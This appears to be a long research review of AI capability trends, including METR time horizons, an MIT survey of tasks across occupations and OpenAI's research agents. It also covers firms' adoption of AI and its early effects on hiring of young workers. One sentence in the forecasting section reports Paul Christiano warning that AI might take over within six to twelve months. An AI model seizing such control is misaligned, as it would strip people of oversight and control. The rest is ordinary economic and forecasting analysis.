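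### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's *time horizon*. METR gives people and AI models the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the people take. It then fits a curve to each model's results and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, regardless of how long the model takes.

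Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the rise in time horizon from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with its previous estimate of 165 days. Much of the difference came from a change in the set of tasks, which lowered the figures for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent.

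The twelve-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR can't locate a model's limit without tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has few long tasks and often has to estimate how long people would need for them. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

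The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. If METR's human testers all took twice as long as typical programmers, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the horizons would still double at the same rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. It remains untested whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, which would create an error that grows with task length and distorts the doubling time too.

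In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

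### Benchmark tasks and real work

The cognitive scientist Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low standard for most jobs. The tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score all of them, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes.

AI companies have begun to publish figures on AI's performance in their own work, which can be compared with benchmark trends. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. He estimates that benchmark trends would predict the same success rate on tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap comes from METR's choice of testers,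 since an expert who knows the software may finish a task up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer. Even a tenfold difference would leave a three- or fourfold gap.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. If we treat the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fit a curve for each month, the task length at which agents succeed half the time rises from just under an hour in March to about 2.4 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark. However, each curve is fitted to only two points, and Naam finds much slower growth at 80 percent success. OpenAI's agents seem to be achieving some success on longer tasks faster than they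 are becoming reliable on short ones.

### Whether progress has sped up

The best models have gained about 14 to 16 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2024. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. The index therefore implies about three doublings a year, or one every four months, which fits METR's trend. But both measures depend mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check, so they could overstate progress on other work.

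METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times, which applies only to tasks that are easy to measure. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. If that is correct, the feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues judged too weak to sustain itself has at least become stronger.

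Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence for the 80 percent figure from the public version. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's earlier gains came from catching up with competitors, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. The case for a lasting acceleration also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress.

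### Crashing waves and rising tides

Most of this evidence is about programming and AI research. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of work. The MIT researchers asked experienced workers to judge what AI produced, to find out which of two patterns automation follows.

In a *crashing wave*, AI completes nearly all short tasks and almost no long ones. As models improve, the boundary moves towards longer tasks. When it reaches the tasks a worker does, AI goes from nearly always failing at them to nearly always succeeding within a short time. In a *rising tide*, success depends only slightly on task length, and each new model does somewhat better at everything.

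Mertens and colleagues started with 18,786 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do at work. They used GPT-4 to select tasks where a language model might save at least a tenth of the time, which left 11,768. GPT-5 then wrote concrete examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and with all the information needed to do the task. Five models, drawn from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each example in up to 700 words. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

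The judges were Americans with at least six months' experience in the occupation, and the researchers did not tell them that AI had written the answers. The judges first confirmed that the example was realistic, then rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would view it. A 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without changes, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43 percent of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible answers. Of the final 60,845 ratings, 60 percent were at least 7, about 50 percent were at least 8, and 27 percent were 9.

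They then fitted this curve to the ratings of 7 or more:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes a person needs)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The slope of −0.27 means that they fall by 0.27 when a task becomes ten times longer. When Mertens and colleagues analysed data from METR's original study in the same way, they found a slope of −1.08. The table compares the fitted curve with one that has METR's slope and the same success rate on one-hour tasks.

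| Time a person needs | Success with a slope of −0.27 | Success with a slope of −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% | 83% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 37% |
| 100 hours | 50% | 17% |

The flatter curve represents a "rising tide", a pattern in which newer models should improve by about the same amount on tasks of every length. They did, although larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on short tasks. The slope was no steeper than −0.39 in any of 22 groups of occupations, and in about half of them the researchers could not distinguish it from zero.

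Mertens and colleagues tested some other explanations for the difference from METR. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks only changed its slope to −0.99, and workers would have had to misjudge task lengths by a typical factor of 5.5 to account for the gap. They think the kind of work matters more, since METR's software tasks usually have a definite right answer.

The format of their survey may also make long tasks look easier than they are and flatten the curve. A week's work in a real office includes finding the right files, asking colleagues questions and correcting earlier mistakes. The survey reduced it to a short description with all the facts supplied, followed by a short answer. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out work with files and repeated conversations. The study is therefore stronger evidence about drafting and advising than about whole projects.

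### The speed of a rising tide

AI capabilities can improve evenly across tasks and still improve quickly. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 AI will produce usable answers to most of the text-based tasks in their data 88 to 97 percent of the time. They project a rate of 78 to 91 percent for answers better than an average worker's.

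They describe these figures as an upper bound because developers may be unable to keep expanding computing power as they have. But the newest model in the survey dates from August 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR reports at Anthropic. If that acceleration is real and extends to office work, the projection could be too low.

Comparing doubling times is misleading here. The task length that AI could handle doubled every 2.7 months in the survey, compared with METR's four months. But when success barely falls as tasks get longer, a small rise in success greatly increases the task length AI can handle. A worker would learn more from how quickly AI improves at a particular task. The table converts the figures above into the time AI would take to go from 10 to 90 percent success, if the log-odds of success kept rising at a constant rate.

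| Evidence | Yearly rise in log-odds | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Text-based tasks across occupations, 2024–25 | 0.36 | 12 years |
| Software tasks, with METR's slope and a doubling every four months | 0.98 | 4.5 years |
| OpenAI research tasks of two to four hours, March–October 2026 | 1.8 | 2.4 years |

The three sources use different tasks, standards and periods, so the comparison is rough. OpenAI's researchers may also have learned which jobs to give their agents. Even so, a programmer appears to have much less warning than an office clerk, but still years rather than weeks.

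The clerk has more time to adapt but fewer occupations to move into. In the survey, AI did best in installation, maintenance and repair, where 69 percent of answers were usable, and worst in legal work, at 50 percent. These figures cover only tasks that involve text, so the repair figure includes answering a mechanic's written questions but not physical repairs. At a rise of 0.36 a year in log-odds, the gap between the two fields equals just over two years of progress. A clerk who retrained for legal work would gain less than two years.

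Jobs could also disappear suddenly even if capability rises smoothly. An insurer that needs 95 percent accuracy before it stops checking claims may change nothing for years while AI improves from 70 to 94 percent, then reorganise the whole department. AI's success rates are similar across many occupations, so employers in several of them could reach that point at about the same time. Steady progress gives a government time to prepare, if it tracks those rates instead of waiting for layoffs.

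### Sudden steps in particular fields

An average over thousands of tasks can hide a large jump in a few of them. The clearest case is hacking, where Claude Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models. Yet Marcus, citing Naam, writes that Mythos Preview was not far from the existing trend on Epoch's general index. A security agency that relied on the index would have had little reason to expect the jump in hacking ability.

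Capabilities are uneven even within one company's research. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help at 79 percent of tasks involving monitoring a model's training, but at only 35 percent of those involving starting the training and 25 percent of those involving writing the code to run finished models. A researcher may therefore delegate one part of the job completely and still do the next part themselves.

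How smooth progress looks also depends on the measure. OpenAI has published its models' *perplexity*, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. While perplexity was barely changing, time horizons grew from minutes to hours, because developers improved what they did with models after their initial training to predict text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden improvement in perplexity is a measurement error, and OpenAI admits that it had little text to test on.

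### When forecasters expect human-level AI

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its December 2025 model gave May 2031 for AI that can develop software almost autonomously and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to Isshiki's article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and superintelligence in 2034?"). These dates were about four years later than the previous model's, partly because the new model included limits on electricity, chips and data-centre construction. By February 2026 the group put AGI between 2029 and 2032, as Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports. It moved its dates earlier again that November, after METR's study of Anthropic.

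Some other forecasters now expect even faster change. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz gives a somewhat under 50 percent chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027. He also describes an interview in which Paul Christiano, who proposed the four-year test for a slow takeoff, warned that AI might take over within six to twelve months. But Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting to METR's study and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

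Sarma and colleagues write that forecasts on the website Metaculus for both weak and strong versions of AGI also shifted, from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025. They found that forecasts in surveys of AI researchers moved in the same direction, though the researchers gave much later dates.

The most recent large survey that Sarma and colleagues could find in early 2026 was run by the research group AI Impacts in 2023. Its median forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The forecast for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. An estimate that changes so much in one year is a poor basis for planning. The respondents also answered when the best model could handle tasks of about four minutes.

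These researchers estimated that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every *occupation* by 2116. Sarma and colleagues interpret the later date as including economic deployment, but respondents were instructed in both questions to consider feasibility, not adoption. The 69-year gap is therefore not an estimate of how long society will take to adopt AI. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together.

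Wording therefore probably explains most of the gap. Sarma and colleagues report that asking about the same milestone in different ways shifts the answers by 10 to 15 years, so phrasing alone would account for about a fifth of the gap. The rest seems to come from asking about occupations instead of tasks. People who think about a surgeon or a judge may picture obstacles that do not occur to them when they read "every task".

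Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress, even over short periods. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast was much too low.

### How to tell even from uneven arrival

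The best test of the "rising tide" description would be to repeat the MIT survey with the same tasks and newer models. At the pace Mertens and colleagues measured, AI that completes a task 50 percent of the time should complete it about 59 percent of the time a year later, with similar gains in most occupations. If AI's success rate in one occupation rose from 50 to 90 percent in a year while the rates in others hardly changed, "rising tide" would be the wrong description of that occupation, even if the average across occupations stayed on trend.

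The repeat should also include longer projects that require the model to find information and work with other people. A flat curve on those projects would answer the main objection to the study, while a steep one would suggest that progress was even because the questions were short and self-contained.

METR's judgment tasks offer another way to check how evenly capabilities arrive. People will have time to see the change coming if the share of model-designed tests that METR's researchers find useful rises gradually across new models, but not if it jumps from none to most with a single release.

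## How fast AI is being adopted, and whether AI can shorten the lag

AI capabilities have improved quickly since 2024, but surveys disagree widely about how many people and firms use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that, at the end of 2025, about 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI and about 41 percent of workers used generative AI in their jobs. The Atlanta Fed estimated that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, a figure TechInformed also reports.

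These figures can all be right because some measure whether people have tried AI, others whether firms use it for anything, and others whether firms have reorganised their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that adoption will take decades depends mostly on how long firms take to reorganise, and the data on that are the poorest.

### Trying AI, using it and reorganising around it

Half of American adults used generative AI outside work in November 2025, up from 36 percent in August 2024. Over the same period, the share of workers using it on the job rose from 33 to 41 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). These figures, like counts of ChatGPT's weekly users, don't distinguish someone who occasionally asks a chatbot to polish an email from a programmer who works with AI all day.

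Daily use at work is a stricter measure of adoption, and it barely rose at first, from 12.1 percent of working-age adults in August 2024 to 12.6 percent a year later. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* cites this as evidence that adoption was levelling off, but that conclusion was premature, at least for broader measures. Allen notes that use at work grew fastest in the last quarter of 2025 for which there are data, and more firms took up AI in 2026.

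The most useful figures on firms come from the US Census Bureau, which asks a large sample of them every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that had was between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to early May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026) and 22 percent by the end of July (Tran, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, 2026).

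Older Census figures are not comparable with these. Until November 2025 the bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10 percent said yes. It now asks about any business function, and the share nearly doubled when the wording changed.

The Census figure also gives a two-person café the same weight as a bank. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that weighting firms by their number of employees raises the figure from 18 to 32 percent. The Federal Reserve attributes the remaining differences between surveys partly to how much use counts as adoption and how much respondents know about what others in their firm are doing. Only about 10 percent of the businesses in the Census sample responded, so even this survey could be off by more than its margin of error.

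Far fewer firms use AI widely than use it at all. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT, so at most about 8 percent of all American firms used it in four or more. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 small-business owners who had attended its training programme. These owners are probably keener on new methods than most. Of this group, 86 percent used AI but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

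Large companies use AI more than small ones. In the Census Bureau's survey, 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with less than 20 percent of those with four or fewer. In a survey of about 6,000 firms in four countries around the end of 2025, 69 percent used AI but 89 percent had seen no effect on productivity, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) ("Does AI not raise productivity?"). This could be the early dip of a productivity J-curve, or AI may not be very useful to most firms so far.

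### How the pace compares with earlier technologies

A logistic curve gives a rough estimate of how fast firms are adopting AI. If every firm will eventually use it, a rise from 18 to 22 percent in seven months implies a steepness of about 0.43 a year. At that rate, adoption takes about ten years to go from 10 to 90 percent of firms. Because the published figures are rounded, the estimate could be anywhere from 8 to 14 years. If only half of all firms will ever use AI, going from a tenth to nine tenths of that ceiling takes a little under eight years. Chen's simulations of a demand spiral assumed much faster adoption, with this rise taking 2.2 years.

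Adoption by firms has not obviously accelerated as AI has become more capable. Under the old Census question, the share of firms using AI grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, to about 10 percent, which implies a steepness of about 0.56. The old and new questions differ too much to establish that adoption has slowed since then, but there is no sign of a surge. Firms have also predicted their own adoption well. Around the start of 2026 they expected the share to reach 22 percent within six months, and it roughly did. In July they expected it to rise another three points over the next six months.

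Comparisons between AI and earlier technologies often mix different measures of adoption. For example, comparing the time ChatGPT took to reach 100 million users with the decades factories took to electrify means comparing signing up for a website with rebuilding a plant. Personal computers are a fairer comparison. Generative AI is spreading about as fast as PCs did in the 1980s, according to the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*. A chatbot costs far less than a computer did, so something other than price must be holding AI back.

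Measured by depth of use, AI has had a much faster start than electricity. People were using it for a small share of working hours within two years of ChatGPT's launch, whereas electric motors took almost two decades to supply a similarly small share of factory power. But the first few percent are the easiest to reach, because people can start using AI without changing anything else about their work.

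### A company that doubled its output of code

Software is the best place to see what happens next, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company that paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output, measured in *pull requests*, within twelve months. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review before it becomes part of the product.

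The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. Simply comparing AI users with other developers would have been misleading, because the early adopters were already much more productive.

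The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The announcement itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI, then kept growing with use until it had roughly doubled after nine months. The researchers' main estimate, which removes the effect of anything that affected the whole company in a given month, is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5 at April 2026 levels of use.

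The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. An alternative method gives an average gain of only 14 percent, although He and colleagues think this method understates an effect that grows over time. Developers do not seem to have inflated the gain by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

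The bottleneck moved to code review. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by having AI review the code:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

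Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests quality did not suddenly collapse. But He and colleagues could not measure slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain.

This is good evidence that AI can shorten at least part of the lag. In less than a year, the company rebuilt one of its central routines, using AI to clear a backlog that AI had created. But the case was unusually favourable, and the company cleared the backlog partly by giving up human checks. Whether the change proves adaptive or maladaptive may depend on what happens when something breaks in code that no employee has read closely.

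### More code, but not many more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined how much of the extra code ends up in software people can use. They combined data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with records of when each one adopted AI tools. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately.

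They looked at three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that complete tasks alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
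| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with effort at the new one, such as reviewing changes or deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of review. With that value, their formula becomes:

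gain at the next stage = (θ/A³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here A is the factor by which output rises at the earlier stage, and θ, which ranges from 0 to 1, is how heavily the next stage depends on that output. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21 percent. Ten times as much code raises it by 26 percent, and even an unlimited amount would raise it no further. The formula holds human effort at the later stage fixed, but programmers can spend less time writing code and more time reviewing it, which would raise the limit somewhat.

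The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in the three months after release has not risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

The study excludes software that companies write for their own use. Narayanan expects AI to lead many companies to write their own software instead of buying it, so the release figures could understate the total benefit.

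### Whether AI can remove the barriers to its own use

People who expect a compressed transition are assuming that AI will overcome obstacles like these much faster than earlier technologies did. That is more likely for some obstacles than for others.

**Integration** should be the easiest, because connecting AI to a firm's files and software is mostly computer work. But at the company He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code collections started since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, and the 12 percent increase was not statistically significant. Many established firms depend on old code. The newer collections also used more modern technology, so age alone may not explain the difference.

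More powerful tools have not yet closed the gap between how much code is written and how much software is released. In Demirer and colleagues' study, autocomplete raised lines of code by 228 percent and releases by 10 percent. Agents that work alongside the programmer raised lines of code by 741 percent and releases by 20 percent, so the gain in code more than tripled while the gain in releases only doubled. The study's model implies that a tool for reviewing or releasing software would raise final output more than an equally powerful tool for writing it. AI could shorten the lag considerably if developers applied it to those later stages.

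**Liability** is harder for AI to remove. A better system makes fewer mistakes, but people still have to settle who pays for them. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) reports that firms use AI less for legal and compliance work and suggests that professional liability may be the reason. Liability seems to matter less for everyday uses. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 74 percent of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on employees' use of it.

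**Trust** depends only partly on how well AI works. According to Gallup figures in *Why your employees aren't using AI* (Jones, 2026), nearly half of workers who don't use AI have ethical objections or worry about privacy and security. Developers could ease the privacy worries by making capable models that run on a firm's own computers. Ethical objections would remain, and more capable AI could intensify the fear of being replaced, which some workers also mentioned. People may also come to trust AI for bad reasons. In He and colleagues' study, the number of pull requests that a typical reviewer approved without comment roughly doubled, probably in part because reviewers were short of time.

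Firms in regulated industries such as finance and health care still use AI. In early May 2026, 34 percent of finance and insurance firms used it, compared with 20 percent of all firms, and health care was close to the national average. Regulation probably has more effect on what these firms use AI for. Rural hospitals in Montana, for example, are training staff to use it for paperwork and for finding medical research, neither of which puts AI in charge of treating patients. AI could help companies prepare regulatory applications and help officials read them. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation might keep people doing a job even after AI could do it equally well at the same cost.

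**Physical equipment** is the barrier that most resembles the one factories faced with electricity. Fewer than 10 percent of businesses in construction, transportation, and accommodation and food services use AI. AI can plan a delivery route or design a part, but better software will not make the owner of a five-year-old truck replace it sooner. Some regional surveys find rapid growth among manufacturers. Human Progress' *Regional businesses are adopting AI without widespread layoffs* quotes one in which about half of manufacturers used AI, up from 26 percent in 2025, although usually only a small share of each firm's workers did so. Nationally, production and distribution are among the functions where firms use AI least, so much of this growth may be in office work.

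The most common reason firms give for not planning to use AI is that it doesn't apply to their business. Better AI could make a large difference here without anyone having to remove an obstacle. A roofing company may have no use for a chatbot but might well want an agent that prices jobs, orders materials and chases late payments.

Rapid improvement can also slow adoption. Tran reports that it is hard to offer advanced AI training that does not quickly become obsolete. A firm that expects a much better product next year has a reason to put off reorganising around this year's. In Montana and North Dakota, businesses expected AI use to fall over the following six months, because a growing number doubted they would still be using it.

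### What would show the lag shrinking

If AI capabilities improve faster than firms adopt them, the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for will grow, even in a year of record adoption.

A sudden change in the Census figures would still be informative. If all firms will eventually use AI and they began adopting it now at the speed Chen assumed, the share using it would rise from 22 percent in July 2026 to about 43 percent in January 2027. Firms expect about 25 percent. If the Census Bureau kept the same question, a result in the thirties would be hard to reconcile with the pace of the past two years.

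Repeating the two studies of developers would show whether firms are also learning to use AI better. If they are, developers who start using AI now should take less than nine months to double their output, gains in old code should catch up with those in new code, and releases should rise nearly as fast as commits. If commits instead rose from 2.8 to 6 times their level without AI while releases stayed at 1.3 times, better models would be producing more code, but the same bottleneck would still be limiting releases.

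Researchers could also measure the lag directly, one task at a time. For insurance claims, they would record when an AI system could first settle routine cases as accurately as experienced staff, and when a tenth of insurers let it do so without checking each case. They would do the same for reading scans, drafting leases and scheduling deliveries, and repeat the exercise as new capabilities appeared. If the typical lag fell from five years to two, the comparison with electricity would look much weaker. But a fall confined to software would be little evidence that hospitals or building sites were adopting AI faster.

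## How workers and governments are keeping up so far

Firms have adopted AI steadily but not explosively, which has given workers and governments a few years to respond. Economists can now see part of the workers' response in payroll and unemployment figures, mostly for first-time job seekers. The simplest measure of governments' response is how many months they take to get from a problem to an enforceable rule.

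### The gap for young workers

The most influential evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow full-time employment at a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million people a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how many of a job's tasks a language model could do, and compares workers of the same age in more and less exposed jobs.

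Between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is now 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, so there is no sign of widespread job loss.

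Measured by the same method throughout, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and 19 percent in June 2026. Earlier editions of the study used a different method and reported declines of 13 and 16 percent. The gap grew by almost half a point a month in the 32 months to July 2025 and by a little over a third of a point a month in the next eleven. It is still widening for young workers, but no faster than before, although AI models improved a great deal in that last year.

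The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay has hardly changed. The decline is largest in occupations where people use Claude to do a task for them, and it disappears where they mostly use Claude for help with their own work. This difference is the study's best evidence that AI contributes to the decline.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and they describe several weaknesses in their study. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees reduces the difference between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 18 to 9 percentage points. Something else may have gone wrong for educated workers, or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

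The timing of the decline is also hard to interpret, because occupations exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic. The relative position of young workers in these occupations has fallen by about 30 points since mid-2020, but about 13 of those points only reversed the boom.

The ADP sample may be the biggest problem for generalising to the whole country, because it contains few small firms and too many exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the much broader American Community Survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. However, Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau found a pattern similar to ADP's in other data. Klement on Investing's *Graduating in the age of AI* summarises his analysis, in which employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell in the most exposed industries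 while that of older workers did not.

### Whether remote work explains it

Many of the jobs that language models could partly do can also be done from home, so researchers who compare occupations may mistake the effects of remote work for those of AI. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) tried to separate the two effects using 243 million records of new hires, taken from résumés, and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The overlap is large, with a correlation of 0.77 between AI exposure and suitability for remote work, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of occupations were identical.

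When AI and remote work are considered separately, the share of new hires going to junior workers fell by about 5 percentage points more by 2025 in occupations two standard deviations more exposed to either one. When Lambert and Schindler analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also compared employers with a similar mix of occupations and found that those that had advertised remote jobs in 2021–22 later hired relatively fewer juniors.

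A plausible reason is that new employees need someone to answer their questions and check their work, which is harder at a distance. In one study that Lambert and Schindler cite, engineers received 18 percent more feedback when they sat near their colleagues.

Other evidence also suggests that remote work, rather than AI, may be hurting young workers. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* dates the start of the relative decline in junior hiring to early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026) reports that the New York Fed found companies had become less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that can be done remotely. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found that new workers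 in these jobs earn less than other new workers, but found no consistent pay penalty for AI exposure.

Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025, however, so they don't cover what happened after the latest models came out. Lambert and Schindler measure the share of hires going to juniors, which can fall just because firms hire more seniors. They also measure what AI could do in an occupation, without knowing whether employers used it. If that measure is less accurate than the one for remote work, the calculation will attribute some of AI's effect to remote work. They simulated this problem and concluded that the measure would have to be implausibly inaccurate to produce their result.

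Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They also found the gap in jobs that people cannot do from home, where the more exposed workers include bank tellers and receptionists, so remote work alone does not explain it.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) also reject the AI explanation, and have suggested the rise in interest rates from March 2022 as one alternative. Adjusting for that rise lowers the estimate only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. But the adjustment uses the effects of interest rates before 2020, mainly on industries that make goods, and may miss how higher rates affected office jobs.

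Remote work and AI may well both be responsible for the decline in junior hiring. Forked Lightning argues that remote work broke office jobs into separate digital tasks, which made the routine ones easier to automate. The distinction still matters for policy. If the problem is remote work, employers could redesign hybrid jobs around training and mentoring, as University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining* suggests. If AI now does the work juniors used to do, better mentoring gives companies little reason to hire them.

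### No spike in graduate unemployment

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the effect in unemployment instead. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official American unemployment rate, to study 22- to 25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree who had left education. They focused on June to August 2026 because graduates enter the job market in those months and their unemployment rate is normally almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

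The unemployment rate among young graduates that summer was 7.3 percent, according to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων*. This was higher than a year earlier but within the normal range. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise compared with the previous four years, or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Official figures leave out people who want a job but have not looked for one in the past four weeks. Counting them added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion. The only hint of a pattern was a link between unemployment in 2026 and jobs that can be done remotely.

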